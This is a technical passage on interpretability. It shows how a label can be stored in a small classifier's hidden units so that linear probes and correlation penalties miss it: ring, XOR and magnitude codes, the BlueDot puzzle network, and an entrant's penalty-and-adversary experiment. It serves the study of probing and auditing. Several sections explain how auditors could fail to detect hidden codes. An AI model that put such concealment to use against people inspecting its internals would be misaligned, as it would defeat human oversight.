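This accumulation depends on the noise being independent across units. If all the units carry the same noise, adding them up cancels none of it, so 64 exact copies of one unit would still have an AUC of 0.56. If the noise in any two units has a correlation of 0.1 within each class, the best readout from 64 units has an AUC of only 0.66, and adding more such units would not raise it above about 0.67.

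Spreading the signal over many independent units doesn't lower the penalty. A single unit with an $R^2$ of 0.39, in a layer whose other 63 units are clean, gives the same linear readout as the 64 weak units. The average penalty over that layer is 0.39/64, or about 0.006, compared with 0.01 for the weak units. With independent noise, the penalty is therefore somewhat lower when the signal is concentrated. Dispersal mainly affects people who inspect units one at a time, because they would miss a dispersed signal but notice a concentrated one.

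### Two units with the same background

Shared variation can lower the penalty a great deal without making the label harder to read. Let $y$ be 1 for country texts and −1 for the rest, in equal numbers. Let $z$ be a unit's response to everything else in the text, such as food and weather, with a standard normal distribution that doesn't depend on $y$. Two units combine them as

$$h_1=z+0.1\,y,\qquad h_2=z-0.1\,y.$$

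Each unit has a variance of 1.01 and a squared correlation with the label of 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. But $h_1-h_2=0.2\,y$, so the difference between the units gives the label without noise. The units have a correlation of 0.98 with each other, so the layer's variance along their difference is only 0.0198. The formula divides the summed penalty, also 0.0198, by this variance and gives an $R^2$ of 1.

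Enlarging the shared part can make the penalty arbitrarily small without changing the difference between the units. If the shared part is $10z$ instead of $z$, each squared correlation falls to about 0.0001, and the difference is still $0.2\,y$.

Subtraction removes $z$ completely only if both units contain exact copies of it. If each unit also had independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference would classify 92% of texts correctly, with an AUC of 0.98. If that noise were as large as $z$, the AUC would fall to 0.58. How much two units leak therefore depends on how closely their backgrounds match, which the penalty doesn't measure.

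An auditor can also miss this leak by simplifying the data before probing. Principal component analysis replaces the units with the directions along which they vary most. Here the first direction, $h_1+h_2=2z$, holds 99% of the variance but no information about the label. The label is entirely in the second direction, which holds the other 1%, so an auditor who drops that direction loses the label. A probe trained with a strong penalty on large weights can also miss it, because recovering $y$ at full size takes weights of 5 and −5.

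This example also gives a reason to combine the unit-to-label penalty with a penalty on pairs of units, such as the DeCov penalty of Cogswell and colleagues. The second penalty would penalize the correlation of 0.98. If it brought all correlations between units close to zero, $C$ would be close to the identity matrix, and the summed squared correlations would again be close to $R^2$. However, it would also restrict correlations between units that have nothing to do with countries.

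Another option is to penalise $R^2$ itself, but this needs much larger batches. If all 64 units are independent of the label, the expected $R^2$ in a batch of $n$ texts is still $64/(n-1)$, which is 0.25 for 256 texts and 0.016 for about 4,000. With 65 texts or fewer, 64 linearly independent units can fit any label perfectly, so $R^2$ is always 1 and gives no useful gradient. A linear adversary is trained to find the same combination of units, but it keeps its weights from one batch to the next, so it can learn from many small batches.

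### Penalised units beside unpenalised ones

When the penalty covers only part of a layer, a unit with exactly zero correlation can still help to reveal the label. Let

$$h_1=z+y,\qquad h_2=z,$$

and suppose that only $h_2$ is penalised. Its penalty is zero, because $z$ is independent of $y$. By itself, $h_1$ has a squared correlation of 0.5 with the label and classifies 84% of texts correctly. Subtracting $h_2$ removes the background and gives $y$ exactly.

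The LessWrong attempt to keep the country concept in 3 of 64 units and clear it from the other 61 has this structure. If all 61 covariances were exactly zero, the 61 units would linearly guard the label, so a linear probe trained on them alone could not predict it. The rest of the network could still combine them with the three reserved units. This matters if the aim is to change the classifier's answer by editing the reserved units. Suppose a later layer computes the country label from $h_1-h_2$, and someone sets $h_1$ to 1 to make the network answer "yes". The layer then computes $1-z$, so the answer depends on food and weather. Measuring each cleared unit's correlation with the label would not reveal this problem.

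*LEACE* gives almost the same example to show how an eraser can use the clean unit. There, the first unit and the label are independent and take the values 1 and −1, and the second unit is their sum. Setting the second unit to zero removes the label, with an average squared change of 2. Replacing the second unit with a copy of the first also removes the label, but the average squared change is only 1 because the copy keeps the part of the second unit that is unrelated to the label. The general method rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the directions that correlate with the label, and reverses the rescaling. It therefore works on the whole layer, including combinations that can't be found by examining units one at a time.

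### Zero on the training texts only

The covariances can also be exactly zero on the training texts but nonzero on new ones. Suppose a layer has 64 units with independent noise, and a correction makes the two class averages of every unit equal on $n$ training texts, half of which mention a country. Because these averages are only estimates, each unit still has a random gap between its class averages on the whole population, with variance $4/n$ in units of the within-class variance. Summing over the 64 units gives $D^2\approx 256/n$.

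With 1,000 training texts, a linear readout could then reach an AUC of about 0.64 on new texts, although every training covariance is zero. With 10,000 training texts, the AUC would be about 0.55. Both figures are for the best possible linear readout, which requires knowing the true gaps, and a probe would need plenty of new data to find it. The calculation also assumes that the network did not adapt its activations to the training texts. A network that has partly memorised them could have much larger gaps on new texts. A change in the kind of text can also create gaps. If food texts become more common among those that mention a country, any unit that responds to food will start to correlate with the country label.

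### Evidence from networks trained to suppress single-unit signals

An early forum exchange, which included no experiments, was about a regulariser that pushed every neuron to be active on about half of the inputs. One commenter predicted that a network could satisfy this regulariser and still solve the task with a distributed code, in which many neurons each carry a little of the information. The commenter expected training to first happen upon some scrambled set of weights that met the regulariser's target for each neuron, and only then to make progress on the task.

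The closest large experiment comes from Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*. They penalised single units in image classifiers for responding more to one class than to the others. Their measure is a selectivity index,

$$SI=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}+\epsilon},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on its favourite class, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all other classes, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A unit here is a whole feature map, with its activation averaged over the image. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one. They averaged it over the units in each layer and then over the layers, multiplied it by a weight, and added it to the loss. The output layer was exempt, because it has to be selective.

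The results for each setting come from 20 networks trained from different random starting points. In ResNet18, a standard image network, trained on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, average selectivity was 0.35 and test accuracy was 51.6% without the penalty. At a moderate penalty weight, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. At three times that weight, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was indistinguishable from the unpenalised level. Accuracy dropped below that level only when selectivity fell below about 0.10. In ResNet20, a smaller network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by 60% had no effect on accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points. In a third network, similar to VGG16, a tenfold cut lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point.

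In these experiments, the penalty applied to correlations between activations and the task label itself, so an accurate network still had to encode that label. A ResNet's output layer computes class scores as weighted sums of the last hidden layer's averaged activations. The classes therefore had to remain linearly readable from those averages, however weakly each unit favoured any one class.

Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the penalty had only moved selectivity from single units into weighted sums of units. They first used canonical correlation analysis, which compares two layers by finding the weighted sums that match best, so rotating a layer doesn't change the result. If the penalty had only rotated the class information, a penalised and an unpenalised network should have been about as similar as two penalised networks. The penalised and unpenalised networks were less similar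 than that at every penalty weight except the smallest one in ResNet18, and the difference grew with the penalty weight.

They then searched each layer for the rotation that made the weighted sums as selective as possible. Like the selectivity of single units, this maximum fell as the penalty grew. But it always stayed above the selectivity of the units, and in the last two convolutional layers it hardly changed. So the layers near the output kept almost all of their selectivity in some set of weighted sums, which is consistent with the argument about the output layer. The comparison between units and weighted sums is rough because the researchers shifted each weighted sum to make its lowest value zero, which can by itself raise the selectivity index.

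Unlike a squared correlation, the index also ignores the spread within classes and changes when a constant is added to the activations. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on the other classes has an index of 0.5. Adding 10 to all its activations lowers the index to 0.08 and leaves its correlation with the dog label unchanged. Part of the measured reduction could therefore come from higher baseline activity, although Leavitt and Morcos report that the penalty had a similar effect on a second measure of selectivity. The experiments show that networks can classify well when single units are barely selective, but not how much linear information a correlation penalty of a given size would leave.

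*Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020) followed up on the first experiments, which it notes used only clean images. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) report in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* that this follow-up found lower selectivity made networks more robust to naturally occurring image changes, while higher selectivity made them more robust to adversarial attacks.

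Ranadive and colleagues applied the selectivity penalty to a larger network, ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet. Selectivity in the early and intermediate layers normally rises sharply in the first epoch, which is one pass through the training data, and then falls. Penalizing these layers strongly from the start lowered accuracy throughout training. The same penalty had little effect if it began after one to five epochs, even though its weight was at least four times the level that had clearly harmed the networks in the 2020 experiments. When the researchers applied it from the start and switched it off after the first few epochs, the network needed more than 20 further epochs to recover. Delaying a correlation penalty might help in the same way, but this finding concerns selectivity for the task's own classes, and a network may not need early selectivity for a label such as the country.

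In a small 2026 experiment, an entrant in an interpretability puzzle used a text classifier of the same design as the 64-unit one and tried to store a text's sentiment in a form that no linear probe could read. The entrant encoded sentiment nonlinearly, as the distance from the centre of a ring in two dimensions of the 64-unit layer. To clear the linear signal from the rest of the layer, the entrant trained the network with a strong loss term that pushed the average activations for positive and negative texts together. The ring's radius predicted sentiment with a score of 0.98, but a linear probe on all 64 units still scored 0.93. Adding an adversary to remove more of the linear signal made the layer unusable for its other purposes.

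By the LEACE theorem, a linear probe could not lower its loss on that layer if the averages were equal, so a probe that fits the label this well suggests that gaps remain. The entrant's explanation was that the layer encoded sentiment redundantly across its dimensions, and that matching the averages left small differences which a probe could detect after rescaling the units. A small gap can separate the classes well in a direction with little variation. For example, a gap of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the squared distance between the averages, but it separates the classes by two standard deviations if the standard deviation within each class is 0.005. A squared-correlation penalty would penalize such a gap in a single unit, because it divides by the unit's spread, but it could still miss a gap in the difference between two units.

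The entrant's eventual solution, called a velocity ring, placed the ring in two reserved coordinates of the change in activations from one layer to the next. A linear probe could not detect sentiment from those two coordinates alone, but sentiment was still linearly decodable from all 64 coordinates of the change.

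## Dependence that leaves no linear trace

Activations can completely determine a label even if every unit's covariance with that label is exactly zero on both training and new texts. The velocity ring had this property, and so do two simpler codes.

### Three codes with zero covariance

In the exclusive-or code, two independent units are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is their product, $y=h_1h_2$. The label is therefore 1 when the units agree and −1 when they differ. (The logical operation exclusive-or, or XOR, is true when exactly one of two statements is true, so the product is an exclusive-or with the sign reversed.) The covariance of the first unit with the label is

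$$\mathrm{Cov}(h_1,y)=\mathbb{E}[h_1^2h_2]=\mathbb{E}[h_2]=0,$$

and the same holds for the second unit and for any weighted sum of the two. The simplest function that recovers the label is the product. Each unit by itself is fully independent of the label, so no test of single units could detect this code, however flexible the test.

The magnitude code needs only one unit. Its activation $h$ is 0 for positive examples and is 1 or −1 equally often for negative examples. The label $c$ is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives. The product $hc$ is always zero and the average of $h$ is zero, so the covariance of $h$ and $c$ is zero. Squaring the activation still recovers the label, since $c=1-h^2$.

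In the ring code, positive examples sit at the centre of a plane and negative examples surround them at $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$, with all angles equally likely. Both classes average to the centre, so no direction in the plane correlates with the label, but the squared distance from the centre, $h_1^2+h_2^2$, separates them. The ring resembles the magnitude code when projected onto any single direction, because only about 6% of its projected points fall within 0.1 of the centre.

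| Code | Recovers the label | What differs between positives and negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | $h_1h_2$ | correlation between the units: 1 and −1 |
| Magnitude | $h^2$ | variance of the unit: 0 and 1 |
| Ring | $h_1^2+h_2^2$ | variance of each unit: 0 and 0.5 |

The exclusive-or code also contains a magnitude code, as a change of axes shows:

$$h_1h_2=\left(\frac{h_1+h_2}{2}\right)^2-\left(\frac{h_1-h_2}{2}\right)^2.$$

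Along the first diagonal, $(h_1+h_2)/2$, the positives lie at 1 and −1 and the negatives at 0. A quadratic probe, a linear probe that also receives the squares and pairwise products of the activations, can therefore read all three codes. With 64 units, this adds 2,080 terms. The quadratic probe fails on more complicated codes. If the label is the product of three independent ±1 units, the classes have the same averages, variances and correlations between units, and only a cubic term recovers the label.

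### Right three times out of four

Linear guardedness limits a linear predictor's convex loss but not its accuracy. In the magnitude code, for example, the rule "positive if the activation is below 0.5" is right on every positive example and on the negatives at 1, and wrong on the negatives at −1. If the classes are balanced, the rule is right 75% of the time, although the activation has zero correlation with the label.

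The rule still has a higher cross-entropy than a constant guess. With the score $0.5-h$, the loss is 0.47 on each correctly classified example and 1.70 on each negative example at $h=-1$. The average is 0.78, compared with 0.69 for always guessing 50%.

Every linear probe on this code has an AUC of exactly 0.5, because both classes are symmetric around zero and a positive example is as likely to score below a random negative as above it. The same argument applies to the other two codes. On the exclusive-or code, however, the rule "positive if $h_1+h_2$ is above 1" is right for three of the four combinations, which gives 75% accuracy. So an auditor who reports only the AUC of a linear probe would miss dependence that a well-chosen threshold would detect.

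### A trained network that hides one feature

BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* (2026) gave entrants a trained network that contains such a code. The network is a text classifier of the same design as the running example, with 64 units in its third layer. BlueDot told entrants that seven of the eight features had a linear representation after one layer, and asked them to find the eighth, explain its geometry, and train a network with a stranger code. More than 100 people submitted correct answers.

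The hidden feature is country. One solver trained a linear probe and a small neural network on the layer's activations for each feature. For the other seven features, both had AUCs of at least 0.995. For country, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.487 and the neural network had an AUC of 0.987.

The solver then tested simple explanations. The best of 63 logical combinations of two other labels matched the country label on only 51.2% of texts. Assigning each text to the class with the nearer average vector was right 49.5% of the time, as expected if the averages coincide. Country texts had shorter activation vectors, but length alone gave an AUC of only 0.79. A quadratic probe on the eight directions of greatest variance reached 0.973.

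The squared terms of a quadratic probe form a symmetric matrix, whose eigenvectors are the directions whose squared projections the probe uses. One eigenvalue was more than three times as large as any other, and its eigenvector had a cosine of 0.87 with the direction that a linear probe uses for food. The squared projection onto the food direction predicted country with an AUC of 0.976. Country texts lie near the middle of that axis and other texts lie further out on both sides, and the side still shows whether the text mentions food.

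A simplified formula shows why this leaves no linear trace. Let $f$ be 1 for food texts and −1 for the rest, let $y$ be the same for country, and let the projection be

$$p=f-\tfrac12 fy.$$

Country texts then have $p$ values of 0.5 and −0.5, and the others have 1.5 and −1.5. If half of the texts mention a country, independently of food, the covariance of $p$ with $y$ is $-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[f]$. This is close to zero in the solver's sample only because about half of the texts (751 of 1,500) mentioned food. If 80% did, the squared correlation between $p$ and the country label would be 0.10. Among food texts alone, the correlation would be −1. An auditor could therefore expose such a code by fitting separate linear probes to the texts with and without each of the other features.

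Another solver trained a probe that had to compress the 64 activations into a few weighted sums before classifying the text. With two sums the probe reached 97.3% accuracy, about the same as a probe on all 64 units, and with one sum it reached 94.7%. When the two sums were plotted against each other, country texts formed four small clusters near a centre and other texts lay further out. A text's direction from the centre predicted food with 98.3% accuracy and sentiment with 98.0%, but country with only 46.3%.

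This solver tested whether the network uses the distance by editing the activations and running the remaining layers. Each edit moved a text towards or away from the centre and left its direction and the other 62 dimensions unchanged. Moving texts without a country inwards flipped the network's country answer in 82.1% of cases, and moving country texts outwards flipped it in 99.2%. The other seven answers changed in at most 1.2% of cases. When the solver gave every text the same average position in the plane, accuracy on country fell to 50.1%, so the network had no other usable copy of the label in that layer.

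### How the linear signal disappears and returns

*Solving the BlueDot Puzzle*, by the entrant who built the velocity ring, reports that a linear probe for country had an accuracy of 99% in the second layer, 43% in the third and 96% in the fourth.

The solver who found the plane traced the loss of linear information to the third layer's rectifier. Before the rectifier, 53 units had negative values for nearly every text, and these units alone predicted country linearly with 98.1% accuracy. The rectifier set those negative values to zero. The other 11 units predicted country with only 47.6% accuracy. The distance code was already present before the rectifier and remained after it, with distance from the centre classifying 93.1% of texts correctly before and 94.8% after.

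The fourth layer turns distance back into a linear signal. Each of the 16 units that matter most for country is inactive on one side of a line across the plane and responds more strongly the further a text lies on the other side. The lines face outwards in different directions around the centre, so the units' sum approximates the distance from it. Along a single axis, two such units are enough, because

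$$|p|=\max(0,p)+\max(0,-p).$$

A network can therefore use a label with no linear trace at the cost of one further layer.

The 43% is below chance, as was the 44.5% that the other solver measured with a linear probe. A comment in the forum discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* offers an explanation for similar scores in another experiment. If a feature and a label are uncorrelated across a small pool of examples, and the pool is split into training and test sets, any chance correlation in the training set has the opposite sign in the test set, so a probe that fits it does worse than guessing. The same effect may have lowered the puzzle scores.

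### Magnitude, radius or exclusive-or

The solvers described the code as a magnitude on the food axis, a radius in a plane, or a "pure XOR" with food. For the XOR description, *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle* projects the activations onto a direction that separates country from non-country texts with the same food label, and multiplies the projection by the sign of food. A linear probe then classifies country with 93% accuracy.

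This agrees closely with the magnitude account. If the sign of the projection shows whether a text mentions food, multiplying the projection by the food sign gives its absolute value. The simplified formula gives $fp=1-\tfrac12y=|p|$, and its term $fy$ is the exclusive-or of food and country. This doesn't conflict with the earlier finding that country is not a logical combination of other labels, because that finding is about the labels, not how the activations combine them.

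The radius account adds a second dimension, which raised the compressed probe's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points and also carries sentiment. This account fits the edits better than a standard exclusive-or does. In an exclusive-or with corners at $(\pm1,\pm1)$, both classes are equally far from the centre, and moving a text directly towards or away from the centre never changes the sign of the product of its coordinates. In the puzzle network, such moves flipped most answers. The radius is therefore the fullest of the three descriptions, and the magnitude on the food axis is a good one-dimensional approximation.

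### How often such codes arise without design

The puzzle network is poor evidence about ordinary training. Its creators chose it because one feature was unusual, and the solver who found the plane suspected they had trained it against a linear probe at that layer.

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) give a clearer example of an unplanned nonlinear code in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one item at a time and update a single state vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The smallest networks, with 48 and 64 units, stored each token in the same directions whatever its position, and recorded the position in the scale of the token's vector. Each new token entered the state at a smaller scale.

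To read the sequence back, the network outputs the token with the largest scale, receives that token as its next input, and removes it from the state, so that the next token has the largest scale. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. A linear code would need 270 separate directions to store thirty tokens in nine positions, while this one needs 30.

They tested the idea by changing one token in the state and checking whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. In 64-unit networks, swapping a scaled token vector worked 87% of the time, while edits that assumed a separate linear subspace for each position never worked. In 1,024-unit networks, the linear edits worked every time, but the scaled edits also worked 94% of the time, so the success of scaled edits doesn't by itself show that a network relies on scale.

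Unlike the three codes above, this kind of code can leave a faint linear trace. In a simplified case, one unit stores three independent digits as a decimal number, with the first in the units place, the second in the tenths and the third in the hundredths. The third digit can be read off exactly, but its correlation with the activation is only about 0.01, so its squared correlation, about 0.0001, would add almost nothing to a penalty. Nonlinear probes can also fail. On the 64-unit networks, both a linear probe and a small neural network that predicted the whole sequence at once failed to decode it, but probes that removed one token at a time succeeded.

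Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers, the architecture of most large language models, and note that an onion representation suits only tasks that read items back in order. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained linear probes to name the token at each position from the final state of several recurrent networks. The probes were nearly perfect on simple recurrent networks but less accurate at some positions in GRUs and in LSTMs, another gated design. This fits the earlier result, although low probe accuracy could also mean that the state had lost the token.

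A limited number of neurons may not be enough to force a network into a nonlinear code. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of linearly readable features a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons. It also finds a gap between what linear and nonlinear decoders can recover. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) attributes the success of linear readouts to architectural constraints.

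Language models use some representations that need more than one dimension. The days of the week and the months lie on circles, and researchers have changed a model's answers by moving its hidden state along the circle. But Monday occupies one part of its circle, so a straight line can separate it from the other days, and these circles are therefore not ring codes in the sense used here.

Comparisons of linear and nonlinear probes in recent models show little sign of hidden nonlinear codes. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) looked for information about how something is said, such as tone of voice, at 19 layers of models that process audio and text. The nonlinear probe's accuracy ranged from 4.1 percentage points below the linear probe's to 0.4 points above it. Because a nonlinear probe can in principle imitate a linear one, the losses suggest that it had too little data or overfitted, so it could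 also have missed a weak nonlinear signal.

A nonlinear probe may score higher because of the probe itself rather than nonlinear dependence in the activations. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that neural-network probes identified words from language models' activations more accurately than linear probes did, but attributed part of the gain to memorisation. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on randomly reassigned labels, which it can only memorise.

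*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used that check on 72 combinations of model and task. The model's own output layer, applied to an intermediate layer, could decode 61 of them. One needed a simple adjustment of scale and offset, five needed a neural-network probe, and no decoder worked on the other five. Without the check, the neural-network probe would have appeared to find an object's colour in all six models, because it scored 0.82 to 0.88 on the real labels. It scored 0.88 to 0.99 on the shuffled ones. The five cases that needed the neural network may still contain linear signal, because the other two decoders are more restricted than a trained linear probe.

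Some language models represent exclusive-ors along linear directions of their own. In one experiment, LLaMA-2-13B was given statements about cities. Each began with "Alice:" or "Bob:", and some contained "not". Linear probes could tell almost perfectly whether a statement had exactly one of "Alice" and "not", though the model had no obvious use for that fact. Without such a direction, a linear probe can still reach 75% accuracy on an exclusive-or by getting three of the four combinations right. In a copy of the model with shuffled weights, the probe did no better than 75%.

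The finding may not be general. One commenter on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* ran a similar test on another model and got no more than 75% accuracy. Another reported that Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, exceeded 75% only in its last layer at one point in training. A third suggested that the exclusive-or arises from interference, because the model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present. *Compressed Computation* (2025) offers a related explanation from a small artificial network in which both a basic feature and an exclusive-or could be read linearly. The largest readout weight was about 13 for the exclusive-or and 4 for the basic feature, so a probe that penalises large weights would tend to favour the basic feature.

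When a model gives an exclusive-or its own direction, removing the linear trace of one input can leave that input encoded nonlinearly. In a variant of the LLaMA experiment, the experimenter grouped statements by whether they contained "not" and subtracted each group's average activation vector from the activations in that group. This made the two group averages equal, so a linear probe could no longer read "not". But linear probes could still read the exclusive-or of "not" and "Alice". If "Alice" also remained readable, as one would expect, a nonlinear probe could combine it with the exclusive-or to recover "not".

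## An experiment that adds the penalty to a small text classifier

One of the three entries that received an honourable mention in the BlueDot puzzle used a squared-correlation penalty. The entrant trained a new classifier of the same design and tried to make three of the 64 units in the third layer encode the country label in a shape chosen before training. The entrant changed the training loss in stages and measured the layer after each stage, so the results show how readable the label was before and after the penalty was added.

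### Two shapes with equal averages

The three reserved units place each text at a point in three-dimensional space. In the first design, a sphere shell, country texts lie close to a small sphere and all other texts lie close to a larger one with the same centre. In the second, a helix tube, the points surround a curve that winds once around an axis like a corkscrew, and country texts lie closer to the curve than other texts. The entrant first tried a helix with three turns, but the later layers did not decode it reliably.

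The shell extends the ring code to three dimensions. Each point on it has the form $\rho u$, where $u$ is a random direction and the radius $\rho$ is $a$ for country texts and $b$ for the rest, with $a<b$. If all directions are equally likely, each reserved unit has zero covariance with the label. Along any single axis, country texts are spread evenly between $-a$ and $a$, and other texts between $-b$ and $b$. If $b$ is twice $a$, a threshold at $a$ on one axis classifies 62.5% of a balanced sample correctly, compared with 75% for the magnitude code.

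The helix also gives both classes the same average if they cover the same stretch of the curve and surround it evenly. It is harder to decode than the shell because a quadratic probe can compute the distance from a centre exactly, but the distance from a helix is not a quadratic function of the coordinates.

Both designs therefore satisfy a squared-correlation penalty from the start, even when the penalty covers the reserved units. The rectifier would set negative coordinates to zero, so the entrant added a constant to the three units, which doesn't affect their correlations.

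The training data label each text yes or no but don't specify its position on a shell or helix. The entrant let training determine the positions and required only that each class as a whole match its target distribution. This can leave the label linearly detectable within subgroups, as in the puzzle's original network. For example, if food texts gathered on one side of the shell, a linear probe fitted only to food texts could detect the label. The entry reports no probes of this kind.

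### Before the penalty

At first, the entrant only forced the values of the three reserved units to lie on the chosen shape and trained the network on its eight questions as usual. The network answered the country question almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999) but barely used those units. When the entrant set them to typical country values and then to typical non-country values, the network's country logit, its score on a log-odds scale, changed by only 0.02 for the sphere and 0.04 for the helix.

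The reserved units did carry some information about the label at this stage. The entrant scored each text by whether its point was closer to the radius intended for country texts or to the one intended for other texts. This score had an AUC of 0.20 for the sphere and 0.12 for the helix. Values below 0.5 mean country texts tended to lie further out than other texts, the opposite of the plan. Reversing the score would give AUCs of 0.80 and 0.88.

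Next, the entrant added an optimal transport loss to spread the points over the whole shape. It matches the texts in a batch to points sampled from the target shape, with every sampled point receiving a match, and penalises the distance between matched points. Points that had bunched together spread out almost evenly, but the classes didn't separate because the loss ignored the label.

The entrant then replaced that loss with a version that matches each class to its own part of the shape, and added two losses on each text's radius. The AUC of the radius score rose to 0.9998 for the sphere and 0.9996 for the helix, but editing the reserved units still changed the country logit by only 0.02 and 0.04. The other 61 units held an ordinary linear copy of the label, and no loss penalized the later layers for using it.

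The table shows both networks at all five stages. The last column gives the change in the country logit when the reserved units switch from non-country to country values.

| Shape and stage | Mean task AUC | Linear probe, all 64 units | AUC from the other 61 units | Effect of editing 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere: shape imposed | 0.9975 | 0.9996 | 0.9996 | 0.02 |
| Sphere: points spread out | 0.9974 | 0.9993 | 0.9981 | 0.02 |
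| Sphere: points placed by class | 0.9962 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 | 0.02 |
| Sphere: penalty and other losses added | 0.9799 | 0.5743 | 0.5758 | 3.08 |
| Sphere: more pressure on the 61 units | 0.9674 | 0.6204 | 0.5728 | 3.50 |
| Helix: shape imposed | 0.9963 | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.04 |
| Helix: points spread out | 0.9975 | 0.9994 | 0.9994 | 0.04 |
| Helix: points placed by class | 0.9949 | 0.9997 | 0.9996 | 0.04 |
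| Helix: penalty and other losses added | 0.9739 | 0.6710 | 0.6071 | 1.90 |
| Helix: more pressure on the 61 units | 0.9576 | 0.5992 | 0.5681 | 2.69 |

### An adversary with a backup

The entrant added the squared-correlation penalty in the fourth stage, along with four other changes. The entrant brought back the loss that spreads the points over the shape, and added a loss that rewarded the network when editing the reserved units changed its country answer but not its other seven answers. The entrant also trained the later layers separately to read the country label from the reserved units, and trained the earlier layers against a linear adversary that received all 64 units.

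The penalty covered all 64 units, including the reserved ones. The entrant added it in case the adversary missed a single narrow channel that tracks the label.

An adversary could miss such a channel if the unit's activations are very small. Suppose half the texts are country texts, and a unit produces 0.01 on those and 0 on the rest. Its correlation with the label is 1, so it receives the maximum penalty. An adversary that starts from a constant guess learns its weight on this unit at a rate proportional to the unit's covariance with the label, which is only 0.0025. To raise its predicted probability from 12% on the other texts to 88% on country texts, it needs a weight of about 400. Reaching that weight could take a very long time, and until then the adversary would put little pressure on the unit.

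The adversary in turn makes up for a weakness of the penalty, because it can detect a label that only a combination of units reveals. But both methods ideally end with zero covariance between every unit and the label, and neither discourages the network from storing the label purely as a distance from a centre.

### After the penalty

The linear probe's AUC on all 64 units fell from 0.9998 to 0.5743 for the sphere and from 0.9997 to 0.6710 for the helix. The network's own AUC on the country question hardly changed, ending at 0.9995 for the sphere and 0.9957 for the helix. The label had become much harder to read linearly, but the radius score, a simple nonlinear formula applied to three units, still recovered it almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9997 for the sphere and 0.9940 for the helix.

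Some linear signal remained. If the activations were normally distributed within each class, these AUCs would mean that the best linear prediction explained about 2% of the label's variance for the sphere and 9% for the helix, down from about 86%. Spread evenly over 64 uncorrelated units, 2% corresponds to an average squared correlation of 0.0003, far below the 0.004 expected by chance in a batch of 256. The penalty would therefore have great difficulty removing the signal. An adversary would be better able to remove it because it learns from many batches.

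Nearly all of the drop in performance was on the other seven questions. The mean task AUC, which includes the country question, fell from 0.9962 to 0.9799 for the sphere and from 0.9949 to 0.9739 for the helix. Without the country question, where performance barely changed, the mean fell from about 0.996 to 0.977 for the sphere and from 0.994 to 0.971 for the helix. On those seven questions, the network ranked a random negative text above a random positive one about five times as often as before. The results don't show whether the losses removed information that those questions needed or the network simply had too many objectives to meet at once.

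The texts also became less evenly spread along the helix. On a scale where 1 means an even spread, the helix's coverage fell from 0.995 to 0.751, while the sphere's stayed above 0.99. This may help explain the helix's higher linear AUC. If country texts bunch along one stretch of the curve and other texts along another, their averages differ and a linear probe can use the difference.

### More pressure on the other 61 units

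The entrant then added a second linear adversary and a second squared-correlation penalty, both restricted to the 61 units outside the reserved space. The entrant kept the original adversary because the network could otherwise make the label linearly readable again from a mixture of reserved and unreserved units.

For the helix, the AUC from the 61 units fell from 0.6071 to 0.5681, and the linear probe on the whole layer fell from 0.6710 to 0.5992. For the sphere, the AUC from the 61 units hardly moved, but the whole-layer AUC rose from 0.5743 to 0.6204. (The entrant's commentary describes the sphere's score on the 61 units as rising, but the results table shows a fall of 0.003.)

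The sphere's whole-layer AUC may have risen because the reserved units picked up a slight linear signal of their own, or because they shared background variation with the other units, which a probe on the whole layer could subtract. The rise could also be ordinary variation between training runs, since the entry gives one value per setting and no spread across random starting points.

The mean task AUC fell again, to 0.9674 for the sphere and 0.9576 for the helix. Without the country question, the averages were about 0.963 and 0.952. The helix also drifted further from its intended shape. Its average radius error was 0.097 before the penalty and the losses added with it, and it now rose from 0.189 to 0.211. The sphere's radius error fell from 0.144 to 0.117.

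### Editing the reserved units

To check whether the final networks used the reserved units, the entrant edited those units on held-out texts and left the other 61 unchanged.

Setting the three units to zero lowered the country AUC to 0.5317 for the sphere and 0.5654 for the helix. Any remaining success had to come from the other 61 units, and the later layers evidently got little out of them. Those units may still have held more information than these layers had learned to use, which a separately trained probe might extract.

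Setting the units to typical country values instead of typical non-country values raised the country logit by 3.50 for the sphere and 2.69 for the helix, which multiplies the odds that the network assigns to "country" by about 33 and 15. These increases were 73 and 47 times as large as the average change in the other seven logits. The training loss had directly rewarded this response, so the test mainly shows that the response carried over to new texts.

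Swapping activations between texts was a stronger test because it used points that the network had produced itself. The entrant paired country texts with other texts and exchanged only their three reserved activations. This shifted the country logit in the expected direction by 4.44 for the sphere and 7.19 for the helix, which was 92 and 128 times the average shift in the other logits. The helix network therefore responded more than the sphere network to its own points, although it had responded less to the designed ones. This is probably because the helix network's points had drifted from the designed shape and its later layers had adapted to them.

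The entrant also moved a point gradually from the country radius to the other radius while holding the 61 units at their average values. The country logit fell at every step in both networks. This suggests that the later layers respond to distance across the whole range between the two radii, not just to the values used in training.

### Separating the penalty from the other losses

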